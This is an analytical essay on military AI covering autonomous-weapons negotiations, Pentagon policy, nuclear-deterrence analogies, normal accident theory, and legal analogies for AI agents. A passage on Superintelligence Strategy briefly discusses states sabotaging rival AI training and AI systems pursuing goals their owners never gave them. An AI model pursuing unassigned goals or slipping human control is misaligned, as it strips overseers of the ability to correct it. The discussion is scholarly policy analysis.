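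According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the experts will meet for ten days a year and recommend in 2028 whether the text should become a binding protocol. They work by consensus, so one state can block that recommendation. The United States had argued for a non-binding document because states could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027.

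Yeni Şafak reported that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate," and the conference settled on "develop." Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

The experts had agreed on a description of the weapons in September, and the conference endorsed it. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. That rules out most target-recommendation software, at least on paper, because a person formally makes those decisions.

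The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how hard this line can be to apply. The operators chose the gas station, and the software reportedly chose the tank. The drone may fall outside the description if the "specific target" was the station, but it falls inside if the target was the tank. States can also accept the wording without accepting its consequences. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate calls the description "descriptive" and says that the text's references to human judgment set no new legal standard.

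The ICRC (2026) proposed rules that would matter more in practice. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and limit the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A drone then could not search for propane tanks at a gas station, even one that soldiers sometimes used. The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would make opacity a legal problem as well as a technical one. That ban had broad support, according to 日本時事新聞, but the experts left it out of the text they agreed on.

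American policy similarly regulates weapons by what they do. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Many of these weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban them or require a person to approve each strike.

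The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal still described that version as governing, but criticized the word "appropriate" as somewhat ambiguous, especially where jamming cuts the link to the operator. The 2023 text excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover an AI agent that plans supplies.

These rules may loosen. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British defense officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets. But even a government that dropped it would be changing its rules for a kind of weapon. Neither the American directive nor the Geneva text treats AI in general as a weapon.

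### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, made an early version of the nuclear comparison in 2018. Nuclear weapons made war far more destructive, but people still decided whether to threaten, attack or back down. Payne argued that AI could change strategy more deeply, because machines that do not share human psychology might make some of those decisions. His comparison depends more on machines making decisions than on destructive power, so it would be weak if commanders used AI only to forecast demand for fuel.

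Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave the comparison a different basis in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that the first state to build it might gain a decisive military advantage or lose control of it, and that either outcome would threaten its rivals. The rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, if those failed, by bombing its data centers. Each state would expect this and hold back from a bid for dominance.

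*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two rival nuclear powers could each strike back after a nuclear attack. The paper also recommends that governments track advanced AI chips as they track the materials for nuclear bombs, and keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

The parallel with deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction discourages a state from using weapons it already has, while the AI version has to discourage a state from finishing a research project. That is closer to threatening an air strike on a reactor before it can make bomb fuel. Such a threat could itself start a war, particularly if the target state had nuclear weapons. And since AI improves by degrees, rivals may not agree on when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. Agreement is harder still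 because even the developers may not know everything their model can do.

AI would also be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some respects. Unlike a warhead, a model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the owner's version intact. Chips are more like uranium, since they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, but the comparison fits large training projects much better than weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drone. Versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249, American export controls do not cover it, and Nvidia says it cannot track the modules once they are sold.

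Two other features of AI give the strategic argument some support. A rival might corrupt a model during training without the owner noticing, whereas a sabotaged power station usually shuts down, and this would make covert sabotage a more plausible threat. An AI system could also pursue goals its owner never gave it, which a bomb cannot do, and this gives rivals a motive for sabotage that nuclear weapons do not. Both points apply to systems more capable and more independent than the software in a drone.

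Horowitz's 2018 claim is about narrow AI, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is about a system that does not yet exist, so both could be right. The disagreement is over the general-purpose agents in between, and whether more capable ones would give a state a sudden, decisive lead or a gradual advantage that rivals could match. Autonomous drones do not settle that question, because they could become common without any state coming close to superintelligence.

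### How far the argument reaches

The functional claim holds for weapons that select and attack targets, so describing AI as an enabler, like electricity, does not make weapons law irrelevant to them. The claim does not extend to the AI model inside the weapon, which could also do harmless work. In an armed drone, for example, the weapon is the aircraft, its explosive and its software together, which is roughly how the Geneva text describes such weapons.

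The conclusion that military AI has broad effects still holds, since many of its uses have nothing to do with choosing targets. The evidence from Ukraine, where software has so far been added to existing drones, is also consistent with the conclusion that no single "AI weapon" will decide a war. That second conclusion would be wrong if something like the superintelligence that Hendrycks and his coauthors describe gave one state a decisive lead.

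Calling all military AI a weapon would also lead reviewers to examine the wrong systems. A program that orders tires would face an unnecessary weapons review. The missile-warning algorithm in Horowitz's example does not select or attack targets, but a false alarm from it could help start a nuclear war.

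## The view that AI is an enabler with a higher accident risk

Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, agrees with Horowitz that AI is not a weapon. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he compares it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, and he too rejects the phrase "arms race." Under the definition he uses, total military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which is far too little to cause that growth.

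Scharre departs from the enabler view on safety because he expects AI to fail in ways that are hard to foresee and worries that rivalry will tempt militaries to field it too soon. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, reached a similar conclusion in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expects complex, opaque and interactive technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects," meaning behavior that appears only when systems interact, and he thinks the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas went further in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), finding it plausible that many uses of AI are even more prone to accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

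People who hold this view can accept that military AI will have broad effects and that no single "AI weapon" will decide a war, but they think AI is less safe than other enablers. Scharre and Maas both base this claim on a theory of accidents that predates modern AI.

### Why some accidents are "normal"

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A normal accident is one that a system's structure makes inevitable over time, though it can still be very rare.

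The Three Mile Island accident began with a leaky seal. As Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, moisture from the seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Pressure kept rising, so a relief valve opened, as designed, but then stuck open. The relief valve's indicator light also failed.

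All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

None of these failures was serious by itself. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see, as when a seal disabled an unrelated pump. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, trouble follows an expected path, with one stopped machine halting the next. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow, as quoted by Maas, defines as "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts, so a failure in one reaches the other before anyone can step in.

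Perrow put these properties on the two axes of a chart and sorted organizations and technologies into its four quarters.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, mines |

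Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled face a contradiction over who should be in charge. The managers of a dam can write central rules in advance because they know roughly how a dam fails. A university has many unexpected interactions, but they unfold slowly enough for each department to sort out its own. A nuclear plant needs a central plan because trouble spreads in seconds, but it also needs people on the spot to be free to improvise because nobody foresaw the trouble. As Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software, the theory holds that this tension makes accidents unavoidable. Researchers who study unusually careful organizations dispute that.

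Adding safeguards does not remove the problem, because each safeguard is another part that can fail, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and adding two safety devices raises that to 66. Most of those pairs will never matter, but someone has to work out which ones do. Maas applies this to AI, where monitoring software and automatic shutoffs may fail without anyone noticing or react in unexpected ways. They may also lead users to trust the system more and take greater risks with it.

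Safeguards still help on balance in most systems. The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island, for example, stopped the nuclear reaction. But Perrow claims that no number of safeguards eliminates the risk.

The theory does not predict how often accidents will happen. It treats any failure as normal, and a system that has not failed may still do so, so a decade without accidents is weak evidence either way. Estimates by people close to a system can also differ enormously. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later. Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of AI. The theory is therefore better for judging which of two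 systems deserves more caution than for forecasting accidents.

### What AI adds to the accidents that electricity already has

Electrical systems have normal accidents too, such as the one at the Three Mile Island power station. Perrow put power grids on the linear side of his chart, though close to the middle, but the 2003 blackout suggests that they can behave like the complex systems on the other side. That August, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees after a software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room. The operators did not know that the alarms had failed or, at first, that the lines were out. The failure spread through the northeastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power.

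Anyone who relies on the electricity analogy should expect AI systems to have accidents, so accidents alone do not set AI apart from electricity. The difference has to lie in how AI accidents begin, how long they last, or how far they spread.

Accidents with AI can begin inside a single part. Engineers know how an electrical transformer behaves, but the combination of many transformers, lines and control rooms surprises them. A single trained model can surprise them because it is opaque. Maas adds that opacity makes it harder to learn from near misses. Engineers recognize an overheating generator as a warning. But when a model correctly identifies a truck for a bad reason, its output looks the same as it would for a good one, so nobody learns that it came close to an error.

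AI accidents can also last longer than electrical ones, because electrical equipment often fails by stopping. When a fuse melts or a breaker trips, the circuit goes dead. The loss of power can kill a hospital patient, but the dead circuit does nothing further. An autonomous weapon that mistakes buses for fuel trucks keeps working, so it will go on to attack more buses.

Some AI systems avoid most of this. Maas gives the example of software that advises on prison sentences. It can be badly biased, but the courts act on it slowly, so people have time to notice a pattern of errors and correct it. In fields such as health care and transport, everyone involved wants the system to work safely, which encourages them to share lessons. He thinks neither condition holds on a battlefield.

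Military uses of AI support Horowitz's claim that the job matters more than the technology, since supply forecasts are loosely coupled and missile warning is tightly coupled. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority. How tightly a planning tool is coupled depends on how long officers have between its recommendation and the strike, so the same tool can be loosely coupled in peacetime and tightly coupled in the first week of a war.

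The evidence for a higher accident rate is indirect. Three Mile Island did not involve AI, and most of the military accidents that Scharre and Maas discuss involved conventional software with human-written rules. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, observe that AI accidents are becoming more common as AI spreads, but wider use could produce more accidents even if each use had become safer. The middle position is an inference from the structure of AI systems, and data on how often fielded systems fail could overturn it.

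### How much harm a system does before people regain control

Scharre judges a system by the probability that it will do something its operator did not intend and by what he calls its damage potential, the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. Together they give the operational risk, the expected harm when a fielded system fails or an enemy misleads it.

Damage potential depends on the task, since a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more dangerous than one with a taser. It also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. It depends most on what the operator can do. With a person "in the loop," the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a person "on the loop," it attacks unless the person stops it. With nobody in or on the loop, people learn only afterward what it did.

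Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and supposes that all four share a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. A targeting flaw matters only if the wrong object is near that radar during the missile's brief search. The Harpy is a drone that circles for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area and dives into whatever radar it finds. It has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, but it destroys only one. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed a person's approval before each launch would be about as safe as the HARM. Without that requirement, the same drone could fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it had no missiles left. Both versions of the reusable drone were hypothetical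 when Scharre wrote, and no country had announced plans for the version that needed no approval.

A reusable drone can also be launched without a decision to attack. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it does not come back. But a commander could send a reusable drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis, and if it could attack without human approval, it might start a war.

Suppose a fault makes an autonomous weapon launch one wrong attack every 10 seconds. If a supervisor stops it after a minute, it will have launched 6. If nobody can reach it for two hours, it will launch 720, unless it runs out of ammunition first.

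Supervision matters most for a weapon that could keep firing for a long time. A drone with eight missiles would run out after 80 seconds, so the supervisor who stopped it after a minute would have prevented only two attacks. At a ground battery with 700 interceptors, the same supervisor would have prevented nearly all of the possible attacks. Software that assigns targets to other units may have no ammunition of its own, but its errors could use up the ammunition of those units.

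This measure also applies to weapons without AI. A naval mine that contains no software may threaten ships for years if it breaks loose. But a drone that can search a wider area than a mine can also cause harm over a wider area if it malfunctions.

### Does a person in the loop make the system safe?

Scharre thinks a person in the loop makes a system much safer. In Perrow's terms, requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling between one attack and the next. His example of good design is the C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks the gun from firing into the areas around them. A person then confirms that each target is a rocket or shell before the gun shoots. The software tracks aircraft better than the person, who is there to handle situations the software's designers did not anticipate.

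Danzig considers humans in the loop to be of "little and declining benefit." Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) reports his argument that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. The operator sees only what earlier software has selected and labeled. If a program misinterprets sensor data and displays "enemy missile," a person with ten seconds to decide has little basis for disagreeing.

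Danzig and Scharre may be describing different benefits of human involvement. Danzig's objection is strongest against the idea that a person will prevent the first wrong attack. Scharre accepts that people often fail to do so. In 2003, for example, operators approved one of the two shots by American Patriot air-defense batteries that brought down friendly aircraft. His main argument is that people who learn of an error can halt the system before it repeats the error many times.

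That benefit depends on learning of the error quickly. An army soon learns that it has shot down its own aircraft, because the pilot's unit reports the loss, but it may never learn that it bombed the wrong house, because of the secrecy and misidentification Sullivan describes. The human fail-safe that Scharre describes would then protect a military's own forces better than it protects civilians on the other side.

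A large salvo can arrive faster than people could approve each shot, so at least 30 countries have air and missile defenses that can fire under supervision without waiting for approval. Scharre thinks the risk is manageable because these weapons defend a ship, base or vehicle, they shoot at objects and not at people, and the crew can physically switch them off. A remote operator would have to rely on a radio link that an enemy might jam or a software command that the malfunction itself might block.

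### When every copy makes the same mistake

People make different mistakes, so one tired operator may misread a screen that the operator beside him reads correctly. Copies of one AI model have the same parameters, so an input that fools one copy will fool the others that receive it. A correlated failure occurs when many copies of one system make the same error at the same time.

Suppose 100 operators each have an independent 1 percent chance of making a certain error. On average, one of them makes it. The chance that none do is about 37 percent, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million.

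If 100 copies of one model replace them, and the copies always err together with the same 1 percent chance, the average is still one error. But 99 times out of 100 no copy errs, and the other time all 100 do.

A commander who compared only the averages would think the two forces equally reliable. Whether she should prefer one depends on whether harm grows in proportion to the number of errors. Misrouting 100 crates at once is about a hundred times as bad as misrouting one, but 100 mistaken attacks on a neutral country's ships may lead to a war, while a single attack may lead to an apology.

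The copies would also look better than the operators during a short trial. In the first test, the operators would probably make at least one visible error, while the copies would most likely make none. Even after ten tests, each under new conditions, there would be about a 90 percent chance that the copies had made no errors. Horowitz warns that people overtrust systems that seem to work, and correlated errors make it easier to overtrust them.

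Real cases fall between these extremes. Human errors are not independent when people have had the same training or the same false briefing. Copies of a model do not always err together, because they receive different inputs. A flaw that makes drones misread trucks in snow has no effect in the desert. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can make every truck look the way the model misreads, so that many drones err at once, when the errors do the most harm. Scharre fears "mass fratricide," in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

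Machines without AI, including electrical ones, can also fail together. He reports that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their computer systems as they crossed the international date line, because testers had missed how the software would handle the date change. The 2011 tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators, which stood on low ground behind the same flood walls.

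AI changes how engineers repair faults. Once they know that a date calculation is wrong, they can correct that line of code and send the correction to every aircraft. They can also send a retrained model to every drone, which is an advantage over retraining 100 people. But an opaque model has no single faulty line to correct, and engineers may not be sure that retraining has removed the weakness in every condition without introducing another.

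### Accidents between opposing systems

Unlike the operators of a nuclear plant or an airliner, armies have opponents who want their systems to fail and who have autonomous systems of their own. Electricity has no close parallel, since rival countries' power grids do not react to each other in a fight.

Suppose two countries send armed drones to patrol the same strait, each programmed to defend itself but not to attack first. The first drone points a radar at the second to identify it. The second drone's software treats that kind of radar signal as preparation for a missile launch, so it jams the signal. The first drone's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires, even though both drones have worked as their designers intended and neither government has chosen to fight.

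Even thorough tests would probably not have caught this, because each country would have had to guess at the other's secret software. Scharre suggests that militaries might reasonably let drones out of radio contact use limited force in self-defense, a posture he calls "fail-dangerous." In this example, even that modest permission could lead to an exchange of fire if both sides granted it.

His main evidence that such accidents happen comes from finance. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission traced the start to an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-speed trading programs then reacted to the sale and to one another. By analogy, Scharre and Maas describe a "flash war," in which automated weapons escalate a conflict faster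 than people can intervene.

The cause of the crash is disputed, which weakens it as an example of an accident. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. An official at the agency that regulates futures trading called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance in orders that helped set off the crash. Independent researchers attribute the crash to a combination of causes. Scharre allows for both explanations and concludes only that automated trading at least helped make the crash worse. Manipulation should still worry a military, because an enemy would have every reason to provoke the other side's software on purpose.

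The comparison with war has other limits. Regulators responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Sudden drops still happen, and more than 1,000 of these halts occurred on one day in August 2015, but the breakers keep a drop from causing further drops. Scharre stresses that war has no referee who can call a halt. Most prices also recovered on the day of the flash crash, whereas a military loss such as a sunken ship is permanent.

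Other differences make the military case less dangerous. Trading programs act in thousandths of a second, while ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach each other, which gives commanders some time to react. Attacks on computer networks are closer to trading in speed, so a flash war seems more plausible there than at sea. Opposing weapons also interact far less often than trading programs do, so there are fewer chances for an accident but also fewer small accidents to learn from. Two countries' autonomous systems might have their first serious encounter in the middle of a crisis.

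### Pressure to field systems too soon

Militaries accept more accidents than airlines do. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, and accidents caused nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the US forces. Scharre does not take this as evidence of negligence, because preparing for war is dangerous and an army that took no risks in training would be worse at fighting.

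He worries about what happens when a deadline is added. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow pattern. That pattern later caused an April 2000 crash that killed 19, but the Pentagon continued with the aircraft.

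The rush to field the V-22 is evidence against Horowitz's presumption that militaries field only what works, though it does not show that AI differs from engines, because the V-22 contained no AI. Its program office wanted a safe aircraft and had a list of the tests it needed, but skipped most of them. Officials fielding a trained model would be in a worse position, since nobody can draw up a complete list of the tests it needs.

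Scharre warned in 2021 that belief in an AI race could produce a "race to the bottom on safety," even if the race itself was a myth. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy has since made the pressure to race official. Lawfare reports that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered wider use of AI, he said military AI would be a race and that "speed wins."

Danzig argues that military superiority may deter attacks but not accidents, and that rivals who copy a new technology may spend less on making it safe. He therefore wants the United States to help its opponents control their own systems through shared reporting, joint emergency plans and treaties.

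An opponent who knows exactly how a system will behave can exploit it. States might partly avoid this by disclosing very little. In the example of the two drones, each country could announce that it treats jamming as an attack, without revealing how its software recognizes targets. But the other side would have to believe the announcement. Scharre notes that during the false alarm of 1983, the Soviet Union could have used a hotline to ask Washington whether the missiles were real. Moscow would have learned nothing from an American denial, because the United States would have denied a real attack as well.

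## The view that AI is a new category: weapon, tool or subordinate

Unlike a generator or a missile, an AI agent can draft a plan for moving a brigade when a staff officer asks it to in plain English. It takes instructions as a subordinate does, but no court can punish it, and anyone who has the model file can run a thousand copies. People who think AI is a new category point to this combination of traits and conclude that commanders and judges will make mistakes if they treat it as just another enabler or weapon.

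Kenneth Payne's point that machines do not share human psychology applies to everyday command as well as to the strategy he wrote about. A colonel controls a captain partly through loyalty, ambition and the fear of disgrace, and she can guess how the captain will interpret a vague order because she was once a captain herself. She can't use those motives to control a model, and her own experience doesn't tell her how it will interpret an order.

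In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) argues from the law of war that every available analogy for autonomous weapons misstates some trait on which the law depends. Her best example is the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The law on weapons requires that someone could use a weapon in a way that respects the distinction, and existing autonomous weapons meet that standard. The law on combatants requires each fighter to draw the distinction personally, which the same weapons fail to do, so the choice of analogy determines whether an army may use them.

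Campaigners on both sides of the debate over killer robots treat them sometimes as weapons and sometimes as soldiers. Supporters of a ban say the robots cannot feel mercy, as if they were soldiers, and then cite earlier weapons bans as precedents. Opponents say armies can use these weapons lawfully, and then praise them for never being tired or vengeful.

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review and argued that the choice among them can shape policy. Most are harmless in conversation. Members of the public quoted in *From tools to thieves* (2025) likened AI to a know-it-all friend, a fairy godmother, and an assistant who should not be "the boss." A comparison with a soldier or a missile has more serious consequences, because a body of law comes with it.

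### Tool and weapon

Calling AI a tool makes responsibility simple. The person who uses a map is responsible for where the column goes, and a company that sold a defective map may owe damages. The tool category fits most military AI, including software that transcribes radio traffic or forecasts demand for tires.

The tool category fits agents less well. Two researchers at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted by Arab News, describe a shift from a "passive, supportive tool towards an active executor." A person using a tool makes the decisions throughout a job, but an officer who tells an agent to find out why spare parts are late has not decided which depots it will write to or what it will order. She is still responsible for using it, but she may be unable to say what she authorized.

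Treating AI as a weapon brings in weapons law, including the review of new weapons. Autonomous weapons now in service have cleared what Crootof calls a low bar, partly because armed forces use them in predictable places. South Korea's SGR-A1, for example, is a stationary armed robot that watches the demilitarized zone. The South Korean government maintains that a human operator always works with it.

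Crootof criticizes the word "weapon" because it makes people picture a single object. A future system might join widespread sensors, uncrewed vehicles and central software, with no single part that a reviewer would recognize as an autonomous weapon. Malware has no physical form and can copy itself from one computer to another.

### Combatant, child soldier and war dog

If an autonomous drone is more like a soldier, the rules on conduct apply to it. One rule, proportionality, forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying this rule takes judgment, so states must train their forces in the law and prosecute grave breaches of it. The comparison rightly focuses on how the drone behaves after launch.

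Both methods of control then fail. Lessons for recruits assume that the recruits already have common sense and a moral upbringing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a program that would block a weapon from firing unless the shot complied with the law of war, but someone would have to anticipate the situations it might meet. In 2012 Arkin thought that in as little as ten years robots might distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as people do, while another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, thought they never would.

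Crootof's objection that algorithms are inflexible is weaker now that language models can apply a general instruction to a situation nobody described to them, though not dependably. Her objection about punishment is as strong as before. She adds that a soldier always keeps some independence, whereas an owner can rewrite a drone's software or switch off its autonomy, and a hacker can take it over.

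Child soldiers also act on their own, and they may be too young to form the intent that a war crime requires. Their commander is already guilty, however, because recruiting or using children under fifteen is a war crime, and Crootof reasons that the commander should also be liable for unlawful acts the children commit. An army could apply the same principle to machines by making whoever deploys them answer for everything they do. But the principle works for children because using them is a crime, one meant to protect them. Drones need no protection from war, and Crootof doubted that states would ban autonomous weapons.

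The closest match she finds is the war dog, which is independent, sometimes unpredictable and incapable of crime. Armies manage dogs through long training, handlers and limited use, and they could do the same with AI. Dogs have also failed in ways that resemble AI failures. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks for practice. German tanks ran on gasoline, so on the battlefield the dogs sought out Soviet tanks, which had the diesel smell they knew from training.

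There is almost no law on animals in war that could be applied to AI. The only mention of animals in a treaty on the conduct of war is a ban on booby traps attached to them or their carcasses. If a dog carrying an explosive went under a school bus by mistake, it is unclear whether anyone would be liable. Dogs also understand only a handful of commands, so they are a poor guide to a system that can misinterpret a two-page order.

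### Mercenary and staff officer

Mercenaries fight for pay and owe a state no allegiance. Under Additional Protocol I, they have no right to be combatants or prisoners of war. Most private contractors fall outside the treaty's narrow definition of a mercenary, but they too work on agreed terms. An officer who wants them to do more cannot just order it and has to get the contract changed.

The mercenary comparison describes the supplier better than the software. Unlike the other comparisons, it reflects the fact that a commercial model comes with someone else's conditions. It fails because a model, unlike a mercenary, is not a person who wants money and can go to prison, and it receives no pay and has nothing to lose.

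A staff officer studies a problem, drafts options and recommends one. The commander decides and remains responsible, whatever the staff advised. The staff officer is the best analogy for planning agents and for software that recommends targets, and it gives a sensible rule that their output should be treated as advice.

That rule depends on the commander being able to weigh the advice. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with AI systems. An officer who checked 100 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. A human adviser could also explain under questioning why she chose a building, and would risk her career by bluffing. A model's explanation may bear little relation to how it reached the recommendation.

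In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that comparing AI to humans is itself dangerous. They argue that language models only imitate deliberation, and that a leader who forgets this may defer to a model when deciding whether to go to war. Even a model that reasoned very well could not take the blame for a war.

### The analogies side by side

The table gives each comparison the same questions. Its last row describes an agent built on a language model.

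| | Takes orders in ordinary language? | Can misread them? | Can refuse? | Can anyone punish or deter it? | Can anyone copy it? | Is a human still liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | No | No | No | No | Only by making another | Yes, the user, or the maker for a defect |
| **Weapon** | No | No, but it can malfunction | No | No | Only by making another | Yes, if the user intended or foresaw the harm |
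| **Combatant** | Yes | Yes | Yes, and must refuse clearly criminal orders | Yes | No | Yes, the soldier and sometimes the commander |
| **Child soldier** | Yes | Yes | Yes, often at great risk | Seldom; national laws differ | No | Yes, the commander who used the child |
| **War dog** | A few commands | Yes | Yes, it can balk | By training, not by law | No | Unclear |
| **Mercenary** | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the contract or by quitting | Yes | No | Yes, the mercenary and sometimes the employer |
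| **Staff officer** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the commander who decides |
| **AI agent** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its training produces refusals | No, but developers can retrain it | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, if someone intended or foresaw the harm |

An AI agent takes orders like a person but, like a machine, cannot be punished. It can also work in a thousand headquarters at once, which no weapon, tool or human subordinate can do. This combination is the strongest evidence for a separate category, but it applies only to agents. A missile-warning algorithm does not take orders in ordinary language and cannot refuse them, so Horowitz can still call it an enabler.

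A new combination of traits also does not necessarily require new law for everything. Crootof gives the example of a self-driving truck, which a court might treat as a vehicle when it applies a speed limit and as a driver or employee when it decides who pays after a crash. Lawyers could choose among the military comparisons in the same way, and she accepts that the weapon comparison is good enough for most autonomous weapons now in use. She wants new rules where no comparison helps, such as for testing, training and accountability.

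The conclusion that military AI will have broad effects still holds, since a strange kind of subordinate can be useful almost everywhere. But an army cannot govern it with the rules it has for equipment, because people may have to ask what an operator's order to an AI meant, a question that never arose with electric motors.

### Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

Soldiers sometimes commit crimes that nobody ordered, so international law has a doctrine called command responsibility. A superior is liable if she has effective control over a subordinate, knows or has reason to know that the subordinate has committed or intends to commit crimes, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

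A captain who hears that her platoon is shooting prisoners and does nothing is liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, although she gave no such order. The case is different if a drone in her unit attacks an ambulance for a reason nobody foresaw. A war crime requires a willful act, which usually means an intentional or reckless one, and Crootof argues that AI cannot yet act in either way. The doctrine therefore does not apply, because the drone has committed no crime for the captain to prevent or punish.

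She can still be guilty in her own right. If she learns that the drone attacks ambulances and launches it again, she is using a weapon recklessly, and the ordinary law covers that.

Some scholars would extend the doctrine to cover attacks that commanders did not foresee. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, suggested in 2013 that it might need amending. The law professor Jens Ohlin proposed graded criminal liability for commanders, and Geoffrey Corn would hold the official who procured the weapon responsible. Crootof thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders of what they could not predict. The existing doctrine accepts that commanders cannot prevent every crime, so they can meet their duty by punishing the offender afterward, but punishing a drone would not meet it.

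She proposes strict liability for states. A government would be liable for harm its autonomous weapons caused, and victims would not need to prove that anyone had been careless. That would give them compensation, which they now receive only if a state volunteers it. It would not satisfy people who think somebody should face trial.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the moral argument in 2007. He argued that a programmer who warned that a weapon might act unpredictably is not to blame when it does. An officer who could not control its choice of target is not to blame either, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons.

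The reply is that the people who bought, tested, approved and launched the weapon each remain answerable for their decisions. The law also already tolerates a similar gap in responsibility. When a conventional missile hits a hospital because its guidance failed, the law treats the deaths as an accident and nobody goes to prison.

That reply is right about the individual accident, but it overlooks that the machine has replaced a soldier's judgment. Investigators can ask whether a soldier who picked the wrong building was reckless, but if software picked it, they can only examine the earlier decisions. Such cases will become more common as armies hand over more choices.

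Legal responsibility then depends largely on what people knew. If tests had shown that a drone mistakes ambulances for trucks in snow, an officer who launched it over a snowy town would be in serious legal trouble. If nobody had tested it in snow, her defense would be better. So the present law may give an army an incentive to know less about its weapons. A state could remove that incentive by treating the launch of an inadequately tested system as reckless in itself.

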